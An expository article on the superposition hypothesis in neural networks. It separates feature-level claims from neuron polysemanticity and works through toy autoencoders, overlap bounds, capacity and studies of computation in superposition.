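# Superposition of features and polysemantic neurons: what remains supported when neuron-level evidence fails

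## Neurons, feature directions and the two claims

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, its *activation vector*, from the list before it. The network's designers choose the length of each list, but training determines what the numbers represent. The designers do not know what a given number means, and interpretability research tries to find out.

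A *neuron* is one coordinate of a layer's activation vector, usually the output of the activation function, a simple nonlinear function that the layer applies to each coordinate separately. The standard example is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If every neuron responded to one recognisable property of the input, we could interpret a network by examining its neurons one at a time, which would be slow but straightforward.

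Some neurons do behave like that. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, Olah and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, found neurons that detect curves at particular angles. They also described one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When they synthesised images to excite it, they got whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no common factor. A neuron that responds to several unrelated properties is *polysemantic*, and in language models, neurons that respond to a single property seem to be the exception. Chan (2024), in *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, cites an attempt in which GPT-4 wrote short explanations for about 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, an early language model. The explanations captured more than half of a neuron's variance for only 5,203 neurons, under 2%. Some of the remaining neurons may have no pattern at all, so they are not necessarily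 all polysemantic.

Since single neurons make poor units, researchers look at directions instead. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, for instance "this text is in French". Its *feature direction* is the vector in activation space along which the network stores the feature's value. The assumption behind this way of talking is the *linear representation hypothesis*:

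$$h(x) \approx \sum_j f_j(x)\, w_j$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activation vector for input $x$, $f_j(x)$ is the value of feature $j$ on that input, and $w_j$ is the feature's direction. If the text is in French and mentions a dog, the sum includes one vector for French and another for the dog. A feature with a neuron to itself is the special case in which $w_j$ points along a coordinate axis.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis, that some concepts have such directions, from a strong version, that all do. The weak version has decent support. Simple linear classifiers can recover many properties from activations, and adding a direction to the activations often changes a model's behaviour in the expected way. There are counterexamples to the strong version, but superposition only requires the weak version to hold for the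 features under discussion.

*Zoom In* already contained an explanation for polysemantic neurons. One layer of InceptionV1 has a clean car detector, and the next layer spreads the car feature over neurons that mostly detect dogs. As long as cars and dogs do not appear together, later layers can still distinguish the two, and the network saves a neuron. Olah and colleagues called this *superposition*. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) generalized this into the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, and trained small networks that do so. This is possible because, although an $n$-dimensional space has at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. If few features are active at once, the small overlaps between these directions rarely do much harm.

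Superposition was introduced to explain polysemantic neurons, and polysemantic neurons have been used as evidence for it ever since. This conflates the claim that many neurons respond to unrelated properties with the claim that features have overlapping directions but their values can still be read from the activations.

### A definition without neurons in it

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, state the feature-level claim in a form that one can check. Take $d$ features with values $f_1, \dots, f_d$ and a layer with $m$ dimensions, so that the activation is $h = \sum_i f_i w_i$. A *readout* $\psi$ is any rule that takes $h$ and returns an estimate of every feature value. Its accuracy on feature $i$ is

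$$R_i^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f_i - \psi(h)_i)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}[f_i]}$$

which equals 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for a readout that does no better than always guessing the average. Now fix a tolerance $\varepsilon$. A set of features is in superposition if

1. each feature's direction has a nonzero inner product with the direction of at least one other feature in the set, and
2. a single readout achieves $R_i^2 \ge 1 - \varepsilon$ for every feature in the set.

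The inner product of two unit-length directions is the cosine of the angle between them, so the first clause means that the directions are not all at right angles. This guarantees *interference*, meaning that a readout that only projects onto one direction also picks up a bit of whatever overlaps with it. The second clause excludes cases where interference has ruined the stored values, and neither clause refers to neurons.

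Feature directions can overlap even when the layer has enough dimensions for all of them. Two directions at 60 degrees in a plane satisfy both clauses, since a little algebra recovers both values exactly. Under an older criterion from Elhage and colleagues, a linear representation exhibits superposition when $W^\top W$, the table of inner products between all the feature directions, is not invertible. It is invertible for the pair at 60 degrees, so this criterion does not count the pair as superposition. The strong form of the claim is more interesting. It holds that more features are readable than the layer has dimensions. To measure this, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines the *packing degree* as the size of the largest set of features that satisfies both clauses, divided by the number of dimensions $m$. The strong form is true when the packing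 degree is above one.

The packing degree depends on which readouts one allows, and Shi and colleagues have a neat example of how much. Let a layer have one dimension, and let it store two independent on/off features with opposite signs, so that $h = f_1 - f_2$. Each feature is on with probability $p$. Read the first as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and the second as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. This is right every time unless both features are on together, in which case they cancel and the readout reports both as absent. That happens with probability $p^2$, and the accuracy works out as

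$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}$$

For $p = 0.01$ this is about 0.99, so one dimension carries two usable features and the packing degree is 2. The best *linear* readout has $R^2 = 1/2$, however rare the features are, so the packing degree under linear readouts is zero for any tolerance stricter than one half. The layer is the same in both cases, so a low score from a linear probe doesn't prove that a feature is missing.

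It also depends on what counts as a feature, and the definition is more permissive than it looks. If a two-dimensional layer stores two quantities $a$ and $b$ perfectly, we can count $a$, $b$ and $a+b$ as three features. With suitable overlapping directions for them, the packing degree is 1.5, even though the layer stores nothing beyond $a$ and $b$. Elhage and colleagues saw "cat" and "car" as features and "cat plus car" as a mixture of two, but they had trouble saying why. They considered defining a feature as any function of the input, or as any property that humans understand, and settled with some reluctance on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They admit that this definition is slightly circular.

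Redundancy also occurs in practice because real features are correlated (text that mentions December often mentions Christmas). Prieto and colleagues deliberately count a layer's use of such correlations as superposition. They call a feature in *linear superposition* if a linear readout can recover it to the stated tolerance, and in *non-linear superposition* if only some other readout can. Anyone who reports more features than dimensions should therefore state the readout and the tolerance, and give some account of how far the features duplicate one another.

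The packing degree can also be below one when the strong form holds. Suppose a layer has three neurons and four rare features. The first two features each get their own neuron, and the last two share the third neuron with opposite signs. All four features are readable, which is more than the number of neurons, but only two overlap with another feature, so the packing degree is $2/3$. A packing degree above one is therefore sufficient for the strong form but not necessary.

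The definition does not require the network to use the information in its activations. The researcher constructs the readout, and a later layer may ignore a value that the researcher can easily recover. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels. The lowest is that the activations contain some trace of the feature, and the highest is that an account of the feature predicts behaviour it was not fitted to. Superposition as defined above is on the second level, accurate readability. Further evidence is needed to show that the network uses a particular direction, or that changing that direction changes what the network does.

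### Two pictures in the plane

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, with values $a$ and $b$. At first, each neuron responds to only one feature, so the feature directions are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ and the activation is $(a, b)$.

Now rotate both directions by 45 degrees. The first feature points along $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and the second along $(-1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, and the two neurons read

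$$n_1 = \frac{a - b}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad n_2 = \frac{a + b}{\sqrt 2}$$

Each neuron now responds to both features. If $a$ is "in French" and $b$ is "mentions a dog", anyone who looks at the neurons separately will call both of them polysemantic. But the inner product of the two directions is still $-\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 = 0$, and $a = (n_1 + n_2)/\sqrt 2$ and $b = (n_2 - n_1)/\sqrt 2$ recover the values exactly. The first clause of the definition fails, so there is no superposition. The features also have enough space, since there are two of them in two dimensions. Shi and colleagues use this example to argue for a definition in terms of directions.

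Any rotation $R$ satisfies $R^\top R = I$, so $(Rw_i)^\top (Rw_j) = w_i^\top w_j$ for every pair of features. Rotating a layer's code therefore preserves the lengths of the features and the angles between them, so it doesn't change how much they overlap. It can still change what every neuron responds to, so polysemanticity depends on the choice of axes.

(A reader may object that a neuron behind a ReLU cannot go negative, whereas $n_1$ does whenever $b$ exceeds $a$. Give both neurons a resting level high enough to keep them positive and the argument goes through unchanged, since adding a constant moves no direction.)

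The other picture has the same two neurons but five features in the plane. At most two nonzero directions in a plane can be perpendicular to each other, so some of the five must overlap, however the axes are rotated. If the five are evenly spaced, as a regular pentagon, each direction has an inner product of about 0.31 with its two neighbours and about −0.81 with the other two. When one feature is on at strength 1, projecting onto its neighbour gives a false reading of 0.31, which a readout can remove by subtracting a small threshold and discarding everything negative. When the two features on either side of a third are both on at strength 1, their vectors add up to a vector exactly along the middle feature's direction, with length about 0.62. If features can take any strength, no readout can distinguish that activation from the middle feature being on by itself at about 0.62.

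Five directions in a plane must overlap, but whether the second clause holds depends on how often features occur together. The pentagon works well as a code for rare features but fails for common ones. Elhage and colleagues found that small networks learn it when their features are sparse enough.

### Where there are neurons to test

Everything said so far about neurons assumes that a layer's coordinate axes are meaningful. In the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, this is true in some parts and doubtful in others.

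An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block multiplies its input by a matrix, applies the activation function to each coordinate of the result separately, and multiplies by a second matrix. Rotating the vector just before the activation function would therefore change what the block computes. Elhage and colleagues call such coordinate axes a *privileged basis*. A privileged basis favors features that line up with the axes, though it doesn't guarantee that they will, and because of it, it makes sense to ask what a neuron responds to.

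The *residual stream* is a running total that each block reads from and adds its output to. Nothing in that process singles out one axis. For transformers with a common form of normalisation, *ARO* (2026) describes how to rotate the stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the network's function at all.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model, trained from different random starting points. A sparse autoencoder (a tool for estimating feature directions) fitted to one copy fails completely on the activations of another, but after a single rotation it explains 0.85 to 0.99 of their variance. Even after the rotation, the autoencoder units that fire on a given input agree much less closely between copies, so these results don't establish that all nine have the same features. Still, a coordinate of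 the residual stream evidently has no stable meaning from one copy to the next.

Residual coordinates are not quite as arbitrary as the theory implies. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, report that some are special in practice. They tentatively attribute this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate. Residual coordinates still aren't neurons in the sense that matters here, and a "polysemantic" one is roughly what we would expect with or without superposition.

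The feature-level claim applies to both MLP layers and the residual stream, but the number of features needed to establish its strong form differs. GPT-2's smallest version has 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer and 768 dimensions in its residual stream. If 2,000 features were readable in each, the strong form would hold for the residual stream but remain open for the MLP layer.

### What follows from a polysemantic neuron

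The inference is sound in one direction. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, at least one neuron must respond to more than one feature. Otherwise, each feature would need at least one neuron to itself, and there could be no more features than neurons.

The counting argument implies only that at least one neuron is shared between features. In the layer with three neurons and four features described above, two of the neurons each respond to only one feature. The argument also doesn't imply that the features on a shared neuron are *unrelated*, as the word polysemantic requires. A network might group related features, such as several winter months, on one neuron.

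Polysemantic neurons do not imply superposition, as the rotated pair of features shows. Chan wrote the 2024 post because researchers and grantmakers kept treating the two ideas as one. The post lists several ways neurons could look polysemantic without superposition. Training may stop at a solution that performs well but mixes features for no benefit. Correlated features may share a neuron because they usually occur together. The network may also store information non-linearly, or in something closer to a lookup table, in which case counting feature directions is the wrong approach.

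Chan's most instructive case is a network of four neurons that learns to multiply two numbers, $x$ and $y$. A convenient way to do this is by the identity

$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2}{4}$$

with neurons that respond to $x+y$ and $x-y$ and piece together the squares. Someone who varies $x$ and $y$ one at a time will find that each neuron responds to both, and may well write "polysemantic" in the notebook. The problem has two dimensions and the layer has four neurons. One could equally say that $x+y$ and $x-y$ are the real features and that the neurons are clean, so part of the polysemanticity lies in the researcher's list of concepts.

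Nobody knows how much of the polysemanticity in real language models comes from such causes. Chan gives no demonstrated case from a real model and expects superposition to account for a substantial part of the polysemanticity. Shi and colleagues say that no one has measured how much each competing explanation accounts for in a trained model. Barez and colleagues call superposition in large language models a hypothesis and "not an established fact".

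Terminology can blur the two claims. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) correctly states that neurons can be polysemantic with minimal interference when features are orthogonal but not aligned with the neuron axes. For brevity, it then uses "more monosemantic" to mean "less superposition". A reader who misses that definition may mistake the paper's later results for results about neurons.

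The strong form implies that some neurons in a layer will respond to several features, so finding such neurons can never count against it. If trained networks without superposition nearly always had polysemantic neurons too, finding them would be almost no evidence for the strong form. It would be strong evidence if such networks rarely had them, but nobody has measured how often they do. A layer in which every neuron responded to a single feature would refute the strong form for that layer, but by Chan's account every serious study of neurons in realistic image or text models has found polysemantic ones.

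### Three ways for a shortcut to fail

A *neuron-level shortcut* is an inference of superposition directly from a measurement on single neurons, such as how many neurons two concepts share, the angle between two neurons' weights, or the variety of the inputs that excite a neuron most. Several such shortcuts have proved unreliable. The consequences for the feature-level claim depend on how they fail.

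A *false alarm* is a positive result where there is no superposition. The rotated pair in the plane produces one on any test that looks for shared neurons. In language models, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, find that much of the neuron overlap between two senses of a word like "bank" comes from the shared word form. Standard metrics would count this overlap as compression of two concepts. Anyone who believed in superposition because of a false alarm should lower their confidence to the level the other evidence justifies. The false alarm does not make superposition less likely than it was before the measurement.

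A *miss* is a negative result where superposition is present. If we sample two neurons from the layer with three neurons and four features, we have a one in three chance of drawing the two clean ones and wrongly concluding that the layer has no superposition. We can't infer from a miss whether features overlap, only that low scores on the same test elsewhere are not good evidence against overlap.

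A *failed prediction*, by contrast, counts against the claim itself. It occurs when the feature-level claim entails a result and researchers find that the result is false. For example, if two known features overlap and both are active, projecting onto one direction must pick up a contribution from the other, of a size fixed by their inner product. If researchers established the overlap and the contribution reliably failed to appear, they would have to reject some part of the account.

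A failed prediction is easy to confuse with a miss, where the method fails to detect features that are present, because the claim seldom entails a prediction by itself. It usually needs further assumptions, such as that the features are linear, that few are active at once, or that a particular type of readout is good enough. Suppose a linear probe recovers two features with an $R^2$ of only one half. That is a failed prediction if the claim was that the features are linearly readable, but it may be a miss if the claim was only that *some* readout works, since the one-dimensional layer above produces exactly this score while carrying both features almost perfectly.

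## What theory and toy models predict at each level

Nobody has a full list of the features in a real network, so when a measurement doesn't match a prediction, it is hard to tell whether the superposition hypothesis or one of its accompanying assumptions is wrong. Toy models avoid this problem because the researcher chooses the features and how often each is active, trains a small network to store them, and can then read every feature direction from the weights.

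### The toy autoencoder

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input, usually through a layer too narrow to copy it. In the version that Elhage and colleagues made standard, the input is a list of $d$ feature values. Each value is zero with probability $1-p$ and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, independently of the rest. A matrix $W$ squeezes the list into $m < d$ numbers, and the transpose of the same matrix, with a bias vector $b$ and a ReLU, tries to restore it:

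$$h = Wf, \qquad \hat f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction $w_i$ of feature $i$. Training minimises the average of $\sum_i I_i (f_i - \hat f_i)^2$, where $I_i$ is the importance the researchers assign to feature $i$.

As a control, Elhage and colleagues remove the final ReLU from their toy model. With $m$ dimensions, this linear network stores the $m$ most important features at right angles and drops the others, however sparse the features are. The network with the ReLU does the same when every feature is always active, but it stores more features as they become sparser. With five features and two dimensions, it gives the two most important features a dimension each when the features are dense. When each feature is zero 80% of the time, it stores the top four as two *antipodal pairs*, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each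 is zero 90% of the time, it stores all five as a pentagon.

We can split the loss by the number of active features. If features are rare, most nonempty inputs have only one. When feature $i$ is the active one, the reading of an inactive feature $j$ before the ReLU is $\langle w_j, w_i\rangle f_i + b_j$. If the inner product is negative, the ReLU turns this into zero and the overlap adds no loss. A small negative bias also removes small positive overlaps, though it slightly shrinks the readings of active features. Overlap causes serious error mainly when several features are active at once, which sparsity makes uncommon.

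The toy model's predictions concern feature directions, not individual neurons, because its outputs depend on $W$ only through $W^\top W$, which does not change when the hidden space is rotated. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained a variant with a second ReLU on the narrow layer, which gives that layer a privileged basis. They used ten features and five neurons, and took the best of 1,000 runs at each sparsity level. When features were dense, each neuron represented one feature. As features became rarer, more neurons represented more than one feature, and at intermediate sparsity the layer contained both kinds of neuron.

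A weakness of this neuron-level result is that the task doesn't require the extra ReLU. In larger versions, training removes the ReLU's effect, for instance by raising the biases until every neuron behaves linearly.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest antipodal pair is the one from the previous section, with two on/off features stored in one dimension as $h = f_1 - f_2$. The ReLU readout's $R^2$ of $1 - p/(1-p)$ comes from dividing its average squared error, $p^2$, by the variance of an on/off feature, $p(1-p)$. For a linear readout, the best possible $R^2$ is the squared correlation between $f_1$ and $h$. Their covariance is $p(1-p)$ and the variance of $h$ is $2p(1-p)$, which gives

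$$R^2 = \frac{[p(1-p)]^2}{p(1-p)\cdot 2p(1-p)} = \frac12$$

The $p$ cancels, so rarity doesn't help. A linear readout cannot switch off the contribution of $f_2$, which varies exactly as much as $f_1$.

The alternative to sharing is to store $f_1$ perfectly and discard $f_2$. If the readout always outputs zero for $f_2$, the total error is $p$, compared with $2p^2$ for sharing, so sharing has lower error when $p < 1/2$. If the readout outputs the average value of $f_2$ instead, the error falls to $p(1-p)$, and sharing has lower error only when $p < 1/3$.

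Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks at each point of a grid of sparsities and importances for a two-feature case like this one. They found sharp boundaries between dropping the extra feature, sharing the dimension with it and giving it the whole dimension. They calculated that the losses of these three solutions cross, which explains why the best one changes abruptly. Shi and colleagues recount that Tom McGrath calculated the loss exactly for a version without biases and found another regime, the "confused feature" regime. When both features are common and important, both weights settle near $1/\sqrt2$, with the same sign. The layer then stores something like the sum of the features, so no readout can recover which of the two was on. This isn't superposition, even though the features' directions overlap completely, because their separate values are lost.

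### How much overlap is unavoidable

Take $d$ unit-length directions in $m$ dimensions, with $d > m$. The table of inner products $G = W^\top W$ has ones on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to $d$. At most $m$ of them are nonzero. The sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal to $d/m$, and is therefore at least $d^2/m$. That sum also equals the sum of all squared entries of $G$, of which the diagonal contributes $d$. Hence

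$$\sum_{i \ne j} \langle w_i, w_j\rangle^2 \;\ge\; \frac{d^2}{m} - d = \frac{d(d-m)}{m}$$

Dividing by the $d(d-1)$ ordered pairs gives a floor for the average squared overlap. The largest squared overlap can't be below this average. If $\mu$ is the size of the largest overlap, ignoring its sign, then

$$\mu^2 \ge \frac{1}{m}\cdot\frac{d-m}{d-1}$$

This limit on $\mu$ is known as the *Welch bound*.

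The pentagon meets the first bound exactly, with a total of 7.5, but its largest overlap is 0.81, above the second bound of 0.61.

For layers of realistic size, the lower bound on the largest overlap between features is very low. For two thousand features in the 768 dimensions of small GPT-2's residual stream, it is only about 0.028. Random directions in that space typically overlap by about 0.036. The strong form therefore predicts that most pairs of features will be almost perpendicular, but one would expect the same of two arbitrary vectors.

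A similar argument applies to linear readouts. For any linear map $V^\top$ applied to $h$, the product $V^\top W$ has rank at most $m$, and the closest rank-$m$ matrix to the $d \times d$ identity differs from it by $d - m$ in squared error. The average $R^2$ for uncorrelated features is therefore at most $m/d$. Two features in one dimension reach this limit, with an average $R^2$ of one half. Under a strict tolerance, a linear probe can't establish the strong form for uncorrelated features, even if the strong form is true.

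This seems to conflict with a theorem of Garg and colleagues (2026), which Shi and colleagues discuss, but the two results measure accuracy differently. The theorem shows that if at most $k$ features are active at once, one linear map can read all $d$ of them to within an error $\varepsilon$ in a layer of width proportional to $k^2 \log d / \varepsilon^2$, so $d$ can be exponentially large in the width. Suppose a feature is on 0.1% of the time and every reading is off by 0.1. A threshold at one half still separates on from off perfectly, but the squared error of 0.01 is ten times the feature's variance, so $R^2$ is about $-9$.

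### Dividing up the dimensions

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat a layer's width as a budget. The *capacity* of a feature is the fraction of a dimension that it gets:

$$C_i = \frac{\|w_i\|^4}{\sum_j \langle w_i, w_j\rangle^2}$$

A feature's capacity equals 1 if no other feature overlaps with it and falls as overlap grows. The capacities of all features add up to at most the number of dimensions, $m$. Elhage and colleagues call the same quantity *feature dimensionality*. Each feature has a capacity of 1/2 in an antipodal pair, 2/3 in a triangle, and 2/5 in a pentagon. When Elhage and colleagues trained networks to represent 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, the features' dimensionalities clustered at such fractions.

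Scherlis and colleagues worked out how a model with quadratic activations best allocates its dimensions among features. Many features get a whole dimension or nothing, depending on their importance. Features of intermediate importance share dimensions only if their *kurtosis*, $\mathbb{E}[f^4]/\mathbb{E}[f^2]^2$, exceeds 3, the value for a normal distribution. Rare features have high kurtosis. For example, a feature that is $\pm1$ with probability $p$ and otherwise zero has kurtosis $1/p$, which exceeds 3 when $p < 1/3$. Both the exact threshold and the resulting geometry are specific to the quadratic model. Its sharing features form one large block, while the ReLU model produces many small shapes.

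Capacity doesn't measure how readable features are. McGrath's confused pair has a capacity of 1/2 per feature, the same as the antipodal pair, which is usable when features are rare.

Three mathematical papers from 2026 make parts of this picture rigorous. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the capacities add up to exactly $m$, the features split into groups that occupy mutually perpendicular subspaces, so features interfere only within their own group. Within each group, the directions form a *tight frame*, which means that they cover their subspace evenly. The pairs and polygons of the toy models are examples. Ivanov and colleagues tested the assumption about capacities only in toy models. In 3,200 training runs with 1,024 features, the capacities added up to nearly $m$, and slightly less when features were very sparse.

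*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) examines how much an autoencoder can reduce its loss by letting features share dimensions. It replaces the ReLU with an odd power $t^q$ and measures the reduction in loss relative to an output of all zeros. With $m$ dimensions and features that are each active with probability $p$, the best reduction without overlap is of order $pm$. With overlap and more than $m^q$ features, it is of order $pm^q$ as long as $p$ is below about $m^{-q}$. For a cubic activation and ten dimensions, overlap improves the reduction by a factor of around 100, up to constants, when features are active less than one time in a thousand. For more common features, the paper's upper and lower bounds do not match.

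*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives the result closest to the original model. They keep the ReLU, restrict the features to on/off values, and ask when the readout identifies exactly which ones are on. For well-spread directions, it succeeds with high probability on random inputs with up to about $m/\log d$ active features. If it has to succeed on every input, the limit drops to about $\sqrt m$. In one arrangement of 50 features in 25 dimensions, their formula guarantees a correct readout for every combination of up to three active features. Some combination of four fails whatever the biases, but they also show a combination of six that the readout gets right. A network could therefore have many more active features than the worst-case limit allows and still rarely make a mistake, provided that the combinations that fail are rare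 in its data.

These theorems show what a network can do with the right weights. Only the training runs of Ivanov and colleagues provide evidence on whether training finds such weights, and none of these results involves a language model.

### When features occur together

Nearly all the predictions so far assume that features occur independently, which isn't true of real text. Elhage and colleagues found that correlations between features affect how their toy networks arrange them. The networks tend to represent features that occur together as directions at right angles. If there are too few dimensions for that, they place the directions close together, and with even fewer dimensions, they keep only the sum of the two features. Features that never occur together tend to get opposite directions.

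Prieto and colleagues trained the same kind of autoencoder on Wikipedia text, with 10,000 common words as features and a value of 1 for each word that appears in a passage. Interference often helps in this setting. "December" and "Christmas" have overlapping directions, so a passage with both words gets a stronger reading for "Christmas" than one with "Christmas" alone. A negative bias and the ReLU stop "December" alone from producing a false reading for "Christmas".

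The algebra is simplest for a linear autoencoder with centred features. Suppose the features are so strongly correlated that their values never leave an $m$-dimensional subspace. The best $W^\top W$ is then the projection onto that subspace, and it recovers every value exactly. Feature $i$ contributes $\|w_i\|^2 f_i$ to its own reading, and the interference from all the others comes to

$$\sum_{j \ne i} \langle w_i, w_j\rangle f_j = (1 - \|w_i\|^2)\, f_i$$

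which is precisely the missing part. This solution also needs smaller weights, with a total squared length of $m$ where the interference-filtering solution needs about $d$. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favors it.

Real word counts only approximate this case, and Prieto and colleagues find both mechanisms in the same network. The directions for the months form a circle, and a linear readout recovers the months with an $R^2$ of 0.98 even though no two directions are perpendicular. The $R^2$ for the word "Beatles" is above 0.5 on real passages but close to zero when it is the only active word. In 81% of the passages that contain "Beatles", the other words improve its readout. In a network with 800 dimensions, 522 words have an $R^2$ above 0.5 with a linear readout, and another 4,073 do only with a nonlinear one. Together, that is about 5.7 readable words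 per dimension, though an $R^2$ threshold of 0.5 is very loose.

How impressive this is depends on what one wants from a feature. A network that infers "Beatles" from "Lennon" and "McCartney" has stored little about the word itself, and it will do badly on a passage that mentions the band without related words. Words with an $R^2$ below 0.3 still have directions close to those of words with related meanings, so a sensible arrangement of directions does not prove that the values are readable.

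Correlation also makes the feature-level claim harder to refute by measuring angles between feature directions, because small overlaps are consistent with independent features and large overlaps with correlated ones. Researchers must first measure how often the features occur together to get a prediction that could fail.

### Polysemantic neurons with room to spare

Lecomte and colleagues (2024), whose work Shi and colleagues summarise, trained networks with at least as many neurons as features. Some neurons became polysemantic even though each feature could have had its own neuron.

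Two features can end up sharing a neuron because of the random starting weights, even when other neurons are unused. Before training, each feature is slightly more strongly connected to some neurons than to others. A pressure towards sparse activations, from a penalty or from noise, strengthens the strongest connection and weakens the rest until the feature has settled on one neuron. Sometimes two features start with their strongest connection to the same neuron, and nothing in the training then separates them. As a rough illustration, if 100 features each settled on one of 1,000 neurons at random, we would expect about five pairs to share a neuron and about 900 neurons to be unused.

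Two features that share a neuron have parallel or opposite directions, so they overlap. If they are rare and have opposite signs, a ReLU can recover both, and the pair meets the definition of superposition. It doesn't meet the strong form, which requires more features than neurons. Polysemantic neurons therefore don't imply a shortage of dimensions. The rotated pair of perpendicular features is a stronger counterexample because its directions don't overlap at all.

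Lecomte and colleagues proved that their mechanism occurs in simplified settings and also observed it in trained models. Under this mechanism, retraining the same architecture from a different initialization should pair up different features. Sharing that follows correlations in the data should be more consistent between runs, as Elhage and colleagues point out.

### Readable features that nobody computed on purpose

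Networks also have to compute new features from old ones, such as "in French *and* mentions a dog". According to Shi and colleagues, Hänni and colleagues (2024) designed a layer that computes the AND of every pair of on/off features at once. Each neuron takes input from a random subset of the features and has a bias of $-1$, so it fires when at least two features in its subset are on. To read the AND of two features, one averages all the neurons connected to both. Other active features occasionally set off some of these neurons, but the average stays close to the right answer if few features are on.

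Surprisingly, the design is hardly necessary. Hänni and colleagues show that suitable random layers already make all pairwise ANDs readable, with an error that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt m$. The readout only has to account for the signs of the random weights.

With $d$ features there are $d(d-1)/2$ pairs, so an untrained layer can have far more ANDs that a probe can read than it has neurons, even though no later layer uses them. If a probe finds "French and dog" in a language model, this shows that the layer contains enough information to compute that AND. To show that the model uses the AND, a researcher has to change it and check whether the output changes accordingly. At the very least, the probe should do better than it does on a random layer of the same size.

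Computing a chosen set of features requires more width than storing them. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, consider networks of fixed depth and precision that can be set up to compute any ordered list of $n$ ANDs from a given family. Such a network needs a width of at least about $\sqrt{n \log n}$, whereas a width of about $\log n$ is enough to store the answers if few are on at once. The bound applies to networks that must handle the whole family, so a specialised network may need less width.

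Trained networks don't necessarily resemble the designs either. *Compressed Computation* (2025) finds that a small network learns all pairwise ANDs with dense circuits that spread each computation over as many neurons as possible.

### The compressed-computation dispute

Whether training produces computation in superposition has proved hard to settle. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 hidden neurons to output $\mathrm{ReLU}(f_i)$ for each of 100 rare features with values between $-1$ and 1. A network could compute 50 of these outputs perfectly and ignore the rest. Each ignored feature would add 1/6 to the loss on average when active, so the average loss would be about 0.083 per active feature. The trained network had a lower loss, which Braun and colleagues took as a sign that it computed more nonlinear functions than it had neurons.

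Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the architecture. The network receives its inputs through a fixed random embedding, and a connection that bypasses the neurons leaks a little of each feature into the outputs of the others. They show that the task is equivalent to fitting

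$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(f) + Mf$$

with an ordinary one-layer network, where the matrix $M$ describes the leak. When they set $M$ to zero, the advantage disappeared. A network that had trained with the leak fell back to the fallback's loss as soon as they continued its training without it. Making $M$ larger improved the loss, up to a point. They couldn't fully explain how the network exploits the leak, and Shi and colleagues note that the curves come from single runs.

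In the network with the leak, each feature draws on a combination of neurons. Computation in superposition should produce the same pattern, so looking at the neurons would not have distinguished the two.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, then removed the leak and changed the loss. (Heimersheim co-wrote all three papers.) Under squared error, the network again handled half of the features and dropped the rest. When they raised the errors to the fourth power instead, it handled all 100. This is plausible because a hundred errors of 0.1 produce the same total loss as a single error of 1 under squared error, but only a hundredth as much under the fourth power. The fourth-power loss therefore favors small errors on every feature over large errors on some.

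In the resulting network, each feature uses five to seven neurons, and each neuron is shared by ten to twelve features. According to Shi and colleagues, transplanting one feature's activation pattern onto another feature's neurons switched the output to that other feature in every pair tested. Hand-designed codes of the same type come within 10 to 20% of the trained network's loss. These results are much better evidence than the original loss comparison because they include an intervention and a working reconstruction of the mechanism. However, the outputs are too weak, with a slope about 0.81 of the correct value.

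*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) rightly treats the two findings as compatible. Small networks can learn to compute in superposition, but training on squared error doesn't lead them to do so on this task. Language models train on yet another loss, which measures how little probability they assign to the correct next word, so neither result carries over to them directly.

### Predictions by level

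| Prediction | Concerns | Conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| As features become rarer, more of them are readable than there are dimensions | Feature directions | Nonlinear readout, few features active at once | Elhage and colleagues |
| Total squared overlap is at least $d(d-m)/m$ | Feature directions | Unit-length directions, $d > m$ | Shi and colleagues |
| The average $R^2$ of a linear readout is at most $m/d$ | Feature directions | Uncorrelated features | Shi and colleagues |
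| Readout errors increase when more features are active together | Feature directions | On/off features, ReLU readout | Ivanitskiy and colleagues |
| Features interfere only within perpendicular groups | Feature directions | Capacities add up to $m$ | Ivanov and colleagues |
| Features that occur together overlap, and the overlap improves their readings | Feature directions | Strong correlations, narrow layer or weight decay | Prieto and colleagues |
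| Pairwise ANDs are readable even from a random layer | Feature directions (readability, not use) | Sparse on/off features, wide layer | Shi and colleagues |
| Neurons change from one feature to several as features become rarer | Neurons | ReLU on the narrow layer | Elhage and colleagues |
| Some neurons are polysemantic even with a neuron available for every feature | Neurons | Random start, pressure towards sparse activations | Shi and colleagues |
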